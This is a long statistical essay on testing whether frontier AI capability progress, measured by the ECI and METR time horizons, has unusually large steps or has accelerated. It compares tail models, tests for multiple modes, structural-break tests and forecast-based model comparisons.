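For the next record after GPT-5.5 Pro, the threshold at a 1% false-alarm rate is 6.4 points if steps follow a normal distribution and 20.1 points if their distribution can have any shape. The real distribution probably lies between these extremes. It may have a heavy tail, meaning the probability of very large steps falls more slowly than exponentially. It may also have several peaks, or modes, if progress combines small updates with occasional breakthroughs.

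### A heavy tail with a finite variance

A common model of heavy-tailed data is Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Here the steps themselves follow a t distribution, unlike in the t-test, so very large steps would be relatively common even if the analyst knew the standard deviation exactly.

Dividing by √3 gives this distribution a standard deviation of 1, which makes it comparable with the standard normal distribution. The probability of a step at least k standard deviations above the mean is then:

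P(step ≥ μ + kσ) = 1/2 − (k/(1 + k²) + arctan k) / π

The lognormal distribution also has a heavy tail. With the ECI mean of 2.22 points and standard deviation of 1.80, and treating both as exact, the thresholds in standard deviations above the mean (and in points) are:

| False-alarm rate | Normal | Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.64 (5.2 points) | 1.36 (4.7 points) | 1.85 (5.6 points) |
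| 1% | 2.33 (6.4 points) | 2.62 (6.9 points) | 3.77 (9.0 points) |
| 0.1% | 3.09 (7.8 points) | 5.90 (12.8 points) | 7.38 (15.5 points) |

At the 5% level, the t distribution has a lower threshold than the normal distribution. Both have the same variance, but more of the t distribution's variance comes from rare extreme steps, so its other steps lie closer to the mean. About 82% of all its steps are within one standard deviation of the mean, compared with 68% for the normal distribution. The two thresholds are equal at a false-alarm rate of about 1.8%. At lower rates, the t distribution's threshold is higher, and the gap grows quickly.

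If steps follow this t distribution but an analyst uses the normal thresholds, the test gives false alarms 3.3% of the time instead of 5%, 1.4% instead of 1%, and 0.6% instead of 0.1%. The mistake is harmless at the 5% level, but at the 0.1% level it makes the threshold 5 points too low, which is more than the entire 4.2-point rise from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The lognormal thresholds are higher still because all of the lognormal's extreme steps are far above the mean, whereas the t distribution is symmetric, so half of its extreme steps are far below the mean. The lognormal is more realistic because steps between records can't be negative.

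Sixteen steps are too few to show which column is right. In any set of sixteen numbers, the largest is at most 3.75 sample standard deviations above the average, because a very large number also raises the average and the standard deviation. The columns differ most beyond that distance. At five records a year, a one-in-a-thousand step would also occur only about once every two centuries.

### When the variance is infinite

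A power law has an even heavier tail. Above some minimum size, the probability that a step exceeds x is proportional to 1/xᵃ, where a is the tail exponent. If a is 3, steps above 8 points are one-eighth as common as steps above 4 points.

The exponent a determines whether the variance is finite. If we divide the possible steps into ranges of 1 to 2 points, 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and so on, squared steps in each range are four times as large as in the range before, but the probability of landing there is smaller by a factor of 2ᵃ. With an exponent of 3, each range adds half as much to the average squared step as the previous one, so the total is finite. With an exponent of 2, every range adds the same amount, so the total is infinite because there are infinitely many ranges.

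At a tail exponent of 2 or below, σ is infinite, so Chebyshev-type inequalities give an infinite threshold at every false-alarm rate. At 1 or below, the mean is infinite too. If AI capability has an upper limit, its steps can't have infinite variance, but the limit may be too far above today's models to help with a test.

Even when the variance is finite, a short history usually understates it. Suppose every step is at least 1 point and the tail exponent is 2.5. The true mean is then 1.7 points and the true standard deviation is 1.5. About half of all sixteen-step histories contain no step above 3.5 points, although such steps contribute 53% of the average squared step. The average variance in those histories is 0.26, compared with a true variance of 2.2, so their standard deviation is typically about a third of the correct value.

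A strict test can produce far too many false alarms when the history contains no large steps. In a typical history without a step above 3.5 points, a t-test set to a 0.1% false-alarm rate has a threshold of 3.4 points. Ordinary steps exceed that threshold 4.6% of the time, so false alarms are about 46 times as common as intended.

When tails are heavy, adding data makes an average more reliable only slowly. According to *How Much Data Do You Need?* (2018), averaging 120 values from a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom reduces the variance as much as averaging 30 values from a normal distribution. A one-sided power law with the same tail exponent requires 543 values for the same reduction. Steps between records have only an upper tail, so the larger number is probably the better guide.

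### Why sixteen steps can't reveal the exponent

An analyst might hope to estimate the tail exponent and calculate a threshold from it. The standard estimate uses the m steps that are at least as large as a chosen minimum, x_min:

a = m / Σ ln(xᵢ / x_min)

*The Effect of Limited Sample Sizes* (2016), which applies the method to solar data, gives an equivalent formula for the exponent of the density, which is higher by 1. It recommends the method as accurate but warns that it is sensitive to small samples. The sixteen ECI steps show how sensitive:

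| Minimum step | Steps used | Tail exponent (95% interval) | Threshold at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 16 | 0.8 (0.5 to 1.3) | 149 points |
| 1.1 points | 13 | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.4) | 20 points |
| 2.0 points | 8 | 2.4 (1.0 to 4.2) | 11 points |

The estimate in the first row implies an infinite mean, the second a finite mean but infinite variance, and the third a finite mean and variance. Uncertainty within a row is just as serious, since moving the exponent in the last row from one end of its interval to the other changes the threshold from about 5 points to more than 90.

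Choosing the minimum by a rule doesn't remove the problem. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) explains that a low minimum biases the estimate by including steps that don't follow the power law, while a high minimum throws away valid data. It adds that the estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only in very large samples.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, uses the tail index ξ, which for a power law is 1 divided by the exponent. Exponential tails have a ξ of 0, and the variance becomes infinite when ξ reaches 0.5. The standard error of an estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√m, where m is the number of values above the minimum. With eight steps and an exponential tail, the standard error is 0.35, so an estimate of 0.5 would be unsurprising even though the true variance is finite. Zhou calculates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 in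 ξ between two groups requires about 1,570 values above the minimum in each.

Zhou's experiments measured the toxicity of language models' answers. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, based on 100 high scores per condition. The pilot data passed a goodness-of-fit test for the assumed tail, but the difference shrank to 0.009 when Zhou increased the number of prompts to 30,000.

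The choice of scale also affected the result. On the original toxicity scale, which runs from 0 to 1, Zhou's estimates of ξ were between 0.9 and 1.2, suggesting very heavy tails. On a log-odds scale, the estimates for the top 1% of scores were zero or slightly negative. A heavy tail in AI progress can also depend on the scale. If gains in METR's time horizon follow a bell curve when measured in doublings, the ratio of each new horizon to the old one follows a lognormal distribution, which has a heavy tail.

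### When one record in ten is a breakthrough

When step sizes have multiple modes, a threshold set in standard deviations can flag ordinary progress as anomalous, even if no step is very far from the mean. Suppose 90% of records add 1.6 points each and the other 10% add 7.6 points. The mean is about 2.2 and the standard deviation is 1.8, as in the ECI series. The large steps lie 3 standard deviations above the mean, even though one in ten ordinary steps is that large.

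A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would give steps at least three standard deviations above the mean a probability of 0.13%. Cantelli's inequality gives an upper limit of 1/(1 + 3²), or 10%, which is exactly the true probability. The one-sided inequality for distributions with a single peak gives a limit of 4/(9 × 10), or 4.4%, which is less than half the true probability.

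The single-peak inequality fails because this distribution has a second peak at 7.6 points, with nothing between it and the main peak. Every large step would exceed 7.3 points, the single-peak threshold at the 5% level, and the false-alarm rate would be 10%.

### A mixture of ordinary and large steps

More realistically, steps vary within each group. If a share w of records are breakthroughs, the probability of exceeding a threshold x is:

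P(step ≥ x) = (1 − w) × P(ordinary step ≥ x) + w × P(breakthrough ≥ x)

The calculation below uses rough values from the ECI series, where the steps to o1-mini and o1 average 6.35 points and the other fourteen average 1.63 points with a standard deviation of 0.85. Two breakthroughs are too few to estimate how much breakthroughs vary, so the calculation assumes a standard deviation of 1 point for them. It also assumes that both groups are normally distributed.

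The share of breakthroughs is also uncertain. Two out of sixteen is 12.5%, but if records are independent, the 95% interval runs from 1.6% to 38%. The threshold depends heavily on where the true value lies:

| Share of breakthroughs | Threshold at 5% | Threshold at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 3.2 points | 6.0 points |
| 12.5% | 6.6 points | 7.8 points |
| 38% | 7.5 points | 8.3 points |

If fewer than 5% of records are breakthroughs, the threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate can lie just above the ordinary steps, because breakthroughs alone can't cause that many false alarms. If more than 5% are breakthroughs, the threshold has to lie among the breakthroughs. Raising their share from 4% to 6% moves the threshold from 3.6 to 5.4 points, because almost no steps fall between those two sizes.

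At strict significance levels, the mixture has a much lower threshold than Cantelli's inequality. With a breakthrough share of 12.5%, the threshold at the 1% level is 7.8 points instead of 20.1. A second mode makes steps of 6 or 7 points common, but it makes a step of 15 points more plausible only if the breakthroughs themselves have a heavy tail.

Another approach is to classify a new record as an ordinary update or a breakthrough and test it against that group alone. Under the t-test at a 5% false-alarm rate, an update would need to add more than 3.2 points to count as anomalous, and a breakthrough more than 9.1. A 5-point step would therefore be surprising for an update but small for a breakthrough. The test for breakthroughs is very weak because there are only two earlier ones. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the t-test's threshold for a breakthrough is 20.1 points, and the rank test can't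 give a p-value below 1/3.

The analyst has to classify the steps without looking at their size. Otherwise, every large step becomes a breakthrough and no update can be anomalous. One possible rule counts a record as a breakthrough if it is the first to use a new training method. But under that rule only o1-mini qualifies, because o1 came three months later and used the same general approach. o1's step of 6.1 points then counts as an update, which raises the 5% threshold for updates from 3.2 to 4.5 points.

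Testing within groups can also miss a change in how often breakthroughs happen. If each record has a 1 in 8 chance of being a breakthrough, the chance that at least two of the next four are breakthroughs is about 8%, and the chance that at least three are is below 1%. Three steps of 6 points in four records would therefore be strong evidence of a change, even though none of them would be unusual for a breakthrough.

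### Testing for a second mode

Whether a mixture is necessary depends on whether the distribution really has more than one peak. Hartigan's dip test, which dates from 1985, measures how far a set of data is from having a single peak. The analyst draws a curve F(x) showing the share of steps that are no larger than x. For a distribution with one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. The dip is the largest vertical gap between F and the best-fitting curve G of that shape:

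dip = min over G of (max over x of |F(x) − G(x)|)

*Z-Dip* (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025) describes how to turn the dip into a test. The analyst draws many samples of the same size as the data from a uniform (flat) distribution and calculates how often their dips are at least as large as the observed one. A flat distribution is the hardest single-peak case to distinguish from a distribution with several peaks, so using it limits false alarms. The critical value falls as the sample grows, so it must be calculated for each sample size.

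The sixteen ECI steps have a dip of 0.097. The critical value at the 5% level is about 0.11, so the test doesn't reject a single peak. But this result gives little information about o1-mini and o1. Their steps make up 2/16 of the data, so a single-peak curve can pass halfway between the levels before and after them and miss by only 1/16, or 0.063. Moving both steps to 60 points wouldn't change this, because the dip depends on how many steps are in a distant group, not how far away it is. A distant group would need at least four of the sixteen steps to give a significant result on its own. Most of the observed dip comes from the gap between 1.3 and 2.0 points and the four steps just above it, at 2.0 and 2.2.

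*Handicap principle implies emergence of dimorphic mating displays* (2015), which looks for two distinct forms of display within animal species, describes the dip test as excessively conservative and insensitive at small sample sizes. A small sample from a flat distribution often has a larger dip by chance than a sample from a distribution with two real peaks. To make the test more sensitive, the paper draws its comparison samples from a single-peak distribution fitted to the data, rather than from a flat one.

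Silverman's test smooths the data into a density curve and finds the smallest amount of smoothing that leaves only one peak. If this takes a lot of smoothing, the data probably have more than one peak. Neville and Brownstein (2018), in *Macros to Conduct Tests of Multimodality in SAS*, report that Silverman's test has more power than the dip test in moderate to large samples. However, the original version tends to find false peaks in the tails. This is a serious drawback for the ECI series because its suspected second peak consists of two steps in the upper tail.

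### Evidence about the shape of AI progress

The series is too short to estimate its distribution, so an analyst has to use other data, such as the AI Impacts data on technological progress over time. Of the 88 discontinuities worth at least 10 years of progress, 39 were worth at least 100 years. A power law with an exponent of 2 would have produced about one that large. The actual ratio corresponds to an exponent of only 0.35, and a power law with an exponent that low has an infinite mean.

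That figure probably exaggerates how heavy the tail is for AI. AI Impacts went looking for jumps, and a step can equal centuries of past progress simply because that progress was very slow. Farmer and Lafond's less selective cost data showed little evidence of heavy tails.

A more general argument is that innovation usually comes from many small advances, and AI should be no exception. Citations can be used as a rough check on this. If you divide each paper's citations by the average for its field and year, most fields have nearly the same distribution, close to a lognormal. If a few advances contributed a larger share of progress in AI than in other fields, citations should be more unequal in AI too.

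This argument concerns individual research contributions, which are only loosely related to steps in the frontier. Citations may depend on how an advance ranks within its field rather than on how large it is. Small advances can also combine to produce a sudden jump. For example, early work on nuclear weapons produced no explosive yield until the parts were combined in a working bomb.

People who expect small advances can also reasonably say that a single big step shouldn't change their minds much, just as seismologists learn little from one large earthquake about how often they happen. Two big steps in a row would be stronger evidence. The steps to o1-mini and o1 were consecutive, but they came from the same general method, so they may be one breakthrough in two releases. If the sixteen steps had come in random order, the two largest would have been adjacent one time in eight.

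Researchers' incentives could make progress over time look smoother than the underlying research. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* argues that researchers often stop improving a system once it beats the record. Its example is batch normalisation, a training technique. The paper that introduced it lowered the record error on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, only from 4.94% to 4.82%, but the post says that removing the technique from later models would make them much worse. Residual networks, another major advance, seem to have been an exception, beating the record by a large margin.

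If this is right, many small steps reflect a decision about when to stop. Steps could then become larger simply because companies started holding models back until they were further ahead. Half of the ECI steps are 1.3 points or less, which fits the argument, but we would also expect this if companies often released minor updates. A reply to the post points out that these incentives add small steps between the large ones without preventing large ones. That would produce the kind of mixture that makes the single-peak threshold unreliable.

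The 2022 post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* tested whether tasks that improved a lot between a small and a medium model also improved a lot between the medium and a large one. For Gopher, a Google DeepMind language model, the gain up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) had about zero correlation across tasks with the gain from 7 billion to 280 billion, and this was still true in log-odds. For PaLM, a Google model with versions of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, the earlier gain explained only 4% of the variation in the later one.

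Critics replied that many tasks had only about 100 questions, so the gains were very noisy. They also argued that dozens of tasks tested on the same few models are closer to one observation than to dozens. The post's author answered that noise alone should produce a negative correlation between neighbouring steps, as measurement error does. That is true, but a real positive correlation could roughly cancel the negative one.

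Even a true correlation of zero would not reveal the shape of the distribution, because independent steps have zero correlation whether they come from a normal distribution, a power law or a mixture. The result is also about individual tasks, while the ECI combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* found that combined scores are much more regular. Its predictions for two collections of tasks, based on models trained with a tenth of the computing power, were off by an average of 6 percentage points. This suggests that surprises on individual tasks partly cancel out. But both analyses study what happens when developers scale up models, so neither measures how often someone invents a new method.

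The clearest evidence of multiple modes comes from repeated training runs. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small models many times with different random seeds, which determine a model's starting values and the order of its training data. In one experiment, they used 200 seeds for each model size, training the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then testing them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that could add the longer numbers and another that mostly failed.

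As the models got larger, the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy generally rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could therefore see a jump even though the probability of success had risen smoothly. The probabilities themselves changed abruptly once, when the number of layers rose from two to three.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. They reset its final layers with 80 different seeds and trained it on a mixture of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the training data, most runs scored close to zero. At 10%, some runs still failed to answer in the required format, while others scored 25% or more, at least as good as guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

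The split also appeared in the probability the models gave to the correct answers, so it wasn't caused only by marking each answer right or wrong. The dip test rejected a single peak in those probabilities with a p-value below 0.001. It used 80 runs in two sizeable groups, whereas the ECI series has only two large steps. The models' overall error in predicting text had only one peak, so the split seems specific to certain skills.

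These experiments measured variation between training runs, not progress over time. They used small models and tested narrow skills, whereas the ECI averages over many abilities, and a company can discard a disappointing run. Still, they show how separate peaks could arise without a sudden change in training resources.

Those peaks may not survive in an index unless different skills improve together. Suppose an index covers 40 skills, and each has a 10% chance of a large gain in any new record. If the gains are independent, an average of four skills make large gains per record, and ten or more do so in only about 0.5% of records. The index then has a single peak and few extreme steps. If all 40 gains depend on the same discovery, no skill makes a large gain in 90% of records, and all 40 do in the other 10%.

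The first reasoning models were probably closer to a shared discovery, since the same method improved both mathematics and coding. An analyst who thinks another such method is plausible shouldn't rely on the single-peak threshold of 7.3 points at the 5% level. Cantelli's threshold of 10.1 points remains valid with any number of peaks if the estimated mean and standard deviation are correct. The mixture gives a more useful threshold of 6.6 points, but using it requires assuming that one record in eight is a breakthrough.

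## Testing whether the pace of progress has changed

Because tests of step size can miss an acceleration, an analyst who wants to know whether progress has sped up has to test the rate itself, using the release dates as well as the scores. The simplest model joins two straight lines at a break date τ:

score = a + b × t + c × max(0, t − τ)

Before the break, the last term is zero, so the frontier rises by b points a year. After the break, it rises by b + c points a year. In the null model, c is zero. The two lines meet at τ, so the model with a break allows a change of pace but not a jump.

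### A break at a date fixed in advance

The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, doesn't require the lines to meet. The analyst fits one line to all n scores, then fits separate lines to the scores before and after the chosen date. The residual sum of squares (RSS) adds up the squared distances between the scores and the fitted line or lines. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test measures whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

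F = ((RSS of one line − RSS of two lines) / 2) / (RSS of two lines / (n − 4))

The second line adds two coefficients, for a total of four. If there is no break and the scores scatter independently and normally around the line, F is usually close to 1.

Suppose an analyst chooses 12 September 2024 as the break date because the first reasoning models came out that day. In the running ECI series, one line through all 17 records has an RSS of 151. Separate lines for the five earlier records and the twelve later ones have an RSS of 15. This gives an F of 58, which is above the critical value of 3.8 at a 5% false-alarm rate. The first line rises 2.7 points a year and the second 13.7.

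A one-off jump would also produce a high F, and the two lines are 8.3 points apart on the break date. To test the pace alone, the analyst can compare the two lines with parallel lines, which allow a jump but no change of slope. The F for the change of slope is 79, above the critical value of 4.7.

Almost all of that evidence comes from GPT-4, which held the record for a year. Without it, the other four early records rise 10.3 points a year, and the difference from 13.7 could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). So a single score determines whether September 2024 looks like only a jump or a jump followed by a lasting change of pace.

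The Chow test will also often detect breaks that aren't there if the frontier behaves like a random walk, because a random walk can wander away from any straight line. Testing the gains in each period instead of the scores largely avoids this. In the twelve quarters from April 2023 to March 2026, the frontier gained 0, 0, 0, 1.1, 3.1, 6.6, 6.1, 2.2, 3.1, 2.0, 4.7 and 3.2 points. The average was 0.8 points a quarter before July 2024 and 4.0 afterwards. The F for this difference is 10.4, with a critical value of 5.0 and a p-value of 0.009. This is still good evidence of a change, but much weaker than an F of 58 suggested.

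### Searching for the date

Analysts often have no break date in mind, so they test many dates and keep the one with the highest F. Each date tested adds another chance of a false alarm. In the quarterly gains, F is highest for a break at the start of April 2024, where it reaches 15.8. The average gain is 0.3 points a quarter before that date and 3.9 after it.

Twelve quarters are few enough to check every order in which the same gains could have occurred, which shows how much the search matters. An F of at least 15.8 occurs at that boundary in 0.8% of the orders, and at one or more of the nine boundaries with at least two quarters on each side in 3.0%. Searching all nine therefore makes a false alarm almost four times as likely.

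The supremum-F test accounts for this by comparing the highest F with the distribution of the highest F when there is no break. Richard Quandt proposed the statistic in 1960, and Donald Andrews derived its large-sample critical values in 1993. These are the standard values for a search over the middle 70% of the data, next to the ordinary ones:

| Coefficients that can change | 5%, fixed date | 5%, best date | 1%, fixed date | 1%, best date |
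|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.84 | 8.68 | 6.63 | 12.16 |
| Two | 3.00 | 5.86 | 4.61 | 7.78 |

The highest F in the quarterly gains is above 12.16, so the table would give a p-value below 1%, whereas counting the possible orders gave 3%. The table's critical values are meant for large samples and can be too low for twelve observations. They also don't apply directly to a line fitted to rising scores, because Andrews assumed explanatory variables without a trend. For short series, shuffling the gains or simulating many series with no break is safer.

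### Choosing a model by fit or by forecasts

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) doesn't set a false-alarm rate. It gives each model a score based on how well it fits and how many adjustable numbers, k, it has:

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln(n)

A lower BIC is better. With 17 scores, each extra adjustable number adds 2.8 to the BIC, so including it lowers the BIC only if the better fit reduces it by more than 2.8. The older Akaike information criterion (AIC) adds 2 per number regardless of the sample size. Both criteria favor models that fit the past closely with few adjustable numbers.

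Analysts can also compare models by out-of-sample prediction. They fit each model to the scores up to some date, forecast the later scores and measure the errors. A complicated model that has fitted the noise will usually forecast badly, so they don't need to add a separate penalty for complexity.

Comparing BIC and testing predictions on later records can give different answers. For the eleven ECI records up to GPT-5 in August 2025, separate lines before and after September 2024 have a much lower (better) BIC than a single line, 8 against 33, even with the break date counted as an extra parameter. But the single line predicted the four records of the next six months slightly better. Its typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 1.4 points, compared with 1.6 for the newer of the two separate lines. Adding the records of March and April 2026 to the test reverses that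 result, with errors of 2.2 for the single line and 1.4 for the newer line.

A model with the wrong slope can still forecast well over a few months if its level is right. Longer horizons expose errors in the slope but leave fewer separate periods to test.

### How often a detector is wrong

Researchers can use simulations to test how well a detector works, because they know whether the simulated progress accelerated. In the paper that introduced the ECI's method, Ho and colleagues generated artificial models whose capabilities grew at a steady rate and then, in some simulations, began growing 2, 4 or 8 times as fast. Benchmark difficulty kept rising at the original rate.

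A typical simulation had 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years. The researchers scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores close to 0% or 100%. They estimated the models' capabilities from the remaining scores, as they would with real data, and fitted a two-piece line to the frontier. The detector raised an alarm if the ratio of the second slope to the first exceeded a chosen threshold.

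With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if all models accelerated. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when every model accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

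The detector is fast but often raises false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated progress with no acceleration, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely with an acceleration as without one. The researchers recommend using it to flag cases for further investigation.

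The false alarms probably occur because the threshold applies to the estimated ratio without accounting for uncertainty in the slopes. The slope of a short second segment is very uncertain. If models arrive at a steady rate, a slope estimated from a year of data is about eight times as precise as one estimated from three months, because the longer period has more models and a wider spread of dates. A detector that waited longer, or required a higher ratio when the second segment was short, would raise fewer false alarms but react more slowly.

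On real data, the same method put the break in April 2024, with capability growing 1.95 times as fast afterwards. That was just below the researchers' threshold of 2, so the detector would not have raised an alarm. When they added sparser data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7.

### Epoch AI's evidence for an acceleration

An Epoch AI analysis of data from December 2021 to December 2025 reached a similar result. It extended the ECI to the period before GPT-4, which matters because a series that starts with GPT-4 begins with an almost flat year. In the extended data, the frontier rose 7.2 points in the year before GPT-4's release, from 118.6 (GPT-3.5) to 125.8.

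The analysts tried 5,000 break dates and fitted a continuous two-piece line for each. The best date was 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before the break and 15.5 after it, an increase of about 85%. The BIC fell from 50.4 for a single line to 47.0 for the two-piece line, and the AIC fell from 48.8 to 43.6.

Those AIC values imply an F of about 10 for the change of slope. If the date of the change had been fixed in advance, the 5% critical value would be 4.6 and the p-value would be 0.007. But for a search over 17 evenly spaced scores, a standard bound on the highest of many correlated statistics puts the 5% critical value at roughly 9 and the p-value at about 0.04. So the acceleration is only just significant after accounting for the search. If the scatter around the lines is correlated over time, the evidence is weaker.

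The two-piece line would have a lower BIC than a single line whenever F exceeded 5.5. By the same bound, this could happen in up to about 15% of series with no break.

Epoch AI also drew 2,000 random samples from its data, with replacement, and refitted both models each time. The two-piece line had the lower AIC in 90% of the samples and the lower BIC in about 80%. These percentages don't give the probability of a real break, because if the original 17 scores bend by chance, most of the samples will bend too. To measure how often chance alone would favor the two-piece line, the analyst would have to simulate scores from the single line instead.

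The samples do help show the uncertainty. The 90% interval for the ratio of the slopes runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the break date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, entirely before the first reasoning models.

However, fitting a continuous line can make a jump look like an earlier change of pace. Because the line can't include a jump in September 2024, it has to steepen before then. The separate trends that Epoch AI published in September 2026 for reasoning and non-reasoning models are 4.7 points apart on o1-mini's release date, and they meet in early February 2024 when extended backwards. A continuous fit could therefore put the break in spring 2024 even if nothing had changed until September.

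The same data also provide some evidence that progress among non-reasoning models sped up earlier, in 2024. The best non-reasoning score rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then 11.1 points in the year from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5. This comparison again depends on the flat year after GPT-4.

### Eight curves and four measures

In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI compared forecasts instead of choosing a break by fit alone. It tested eight curves:

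- a single straight line
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models
- a line with at most one break, chosen by BIC
- a line whose growth accelerates logarithmically
- a quadratic curve
- a power law
- an exponential curve
- a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

It fitted them to four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML V2.

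Expanding-window cross-validation repeats the forecasting test with more and more data. For the ECI, the first forecasts used only data up to June 2024. The analysts forecast the later scores, added one observation, refitted the curves and repeated the process. Before comparing the results, they chose errors over six months as the main measure. They also prepared each dataset in four ways, such as keeping only record-setting models or only the best score on each day. They say their main conclusions held for all four.

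Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models forecast best on the first three measures. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the comparison supports a speedup more strongly than it supports any particular growth rate. On WeirdML, a single line did best.

The shortage of early data may explain why WeirdML differs, but Epoch AI suggests that another reason may be that it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup that recent training hasn't focused on. The three measures that accelerated concentrate on mathematics and programming, where reinforcement learning is easier because computers can check answers automatically. Progress on other tasks may not have sped up as much.

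To check how robust the ranking was, the analysts repeated the comparison after dropping single observations or blocks of 10% of the data. They counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI calls this "an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test," and the 5% is not a false-alarm rate. The winning curve also benefited from hindsight, because the analysts already knew that reasoning models were important when they chose the split.

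In the September 2026 update, Epoch AI found that reasoning models had improved linearly at 14 points a year since o1-mini, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models up to GPT-4.5. The ratio of these rates is not directly comparable with the earlier ratio of 15.5 to 8.3, because the earlier analysis compared the whole frontier before and after a date, while this one compares two kinds of model that overlapped for several months.

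### The dispute over METR's trend

Researchers disagree more about METR's time horizons, although they use nearly the same measurements. METR originally estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and noted that the doubling time might have fallen to three to five months in 2024. *METR Time Horizons* points out that the faster estimate is based on only six models.

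A two-piece line through the logarithms of the record horizons has a lower BIC than a single line. This usually remains true when analysts leave out a random fifth of the models, and half of the resulting break dates fall between late February and early May 2024. But these reduced datasets share most of their models, so they are bound to give similar results. For a simple average, the spread across such datasets is only about half the true sampling error.

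A Bayesian analysis by Korenblit also put the break in early 2024, but a straight line fitted almost as well. Weighting the models by predictive accuracy gave the two-piece model 64% of the weight, which Korenblit calls "a lean, not a clear win."

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off all fit the newer data about equally well, but give very different forecasts. With the straight line, the horizon reaches one month in September 2028 and 125 years in July 2032, while with the quadratic it reaches them in November 2027 and December 2029. With the curve that levels off, it almost never reaches either.

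This doesn't contradict a break in 2024, because the newer data begin at about the time of the suspected break. They can show whether progress has accelerated further since then, but they cover too little of the earlier period for a comparison. When the post adds the older models, a visible kink appears that the smooth curves don't fit well.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, and found that it had already passed its steepest point, on 6 June 2025. On the models used for fitting, the sigmoid's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

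The difference arises partly because the sigmoid minimises squared errors in minutes, while METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. In minutes, missing GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes by 10% adds 188 to the total squared error, while missing GPT-4's horizon of 5.4 minutes by 100% adds only 29. The newest models therefore largely determine the sigmoid, and measuring error in minutes favours it. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and say they want to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to offer a rigorous alternative.

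Later measurements are strong evidence against this curve. A sigmoid is steepest at half its final height. The records on either side of this curve's steepest point, in June 2025, were 91 minutes for o3 and 110 minutes for Grok 4, so it should level off at around 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the newest model in the analysis, had a horizon of 289 minutes on METR's original tasks, and Opus 4.6 reached 719 minutes on the updated tasks. These results don't rule out a later plateau. A second model by Ge and colleagues multiplies separate sigmoids for basic and reasoning abilities, and its reasoning sigmoid isn't steepest until June 2026.

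### Could both measures be wrong in the same way?

The ECI and METR's time horizon both show a break in 2024, but their agreement adds little evidence if a shared feature of the measurements distorts both. The two measures cover many of the same models, lean towards mathematics and programming, and are based on an assumed logistic curve.

The choice of tasks can substantially change the estimated pace of progress. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89, a 22% increase in the rate of growth. Although the models had not changed, the estimated time horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

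The logistic assumption is a less convincing explanation. *How to game the METR plot* argues that this assumption almost guarantees a straight line in the logarithm of the horizon, but according to a reply in its discussion, many other curves for the success rate give the same exponential trend. Stretching the whole scale by the same factor would not change the ratio of the slopes, so the distortion could create a false acceleration only if it grew from about 2024.

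The changing mix of benchmarks could also have done that, just as it may have inflated the September 2024 jump. Nearly half of the benchmarks Ho and colleagues used came out after o1-mini.

Ho and colleagues refitted the index to 100 random selections of benchmarks, and the overall rate of progress stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year in 95% of them. They also compared benchmarks on which leading companies had reported results with the rest. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences almost as large. Neither check tested the acceleration itself. Repeating the random selections and calculating the ratio of slopes each time would show whether the break depends on a few benchmarks.

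Running models from before and after the break on one fixed set of tasks, with the same software and scoring rules, would give a stronger answer. The tasks would have to be hard enough to challenge the newest models and easy enough for the oldest to solve some. They should also include work that computers can't easily check, because training has focused less on it. If success rates on such tasks also began rising faster in 2024, a change in the mix of benchmarks could not explain the acceleration. If only the mathematics and programming tasks showed this change, the acceleration would be real but narrower than a single index suggests.

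## A laboratory's test in use: Anthropic's slope ratio

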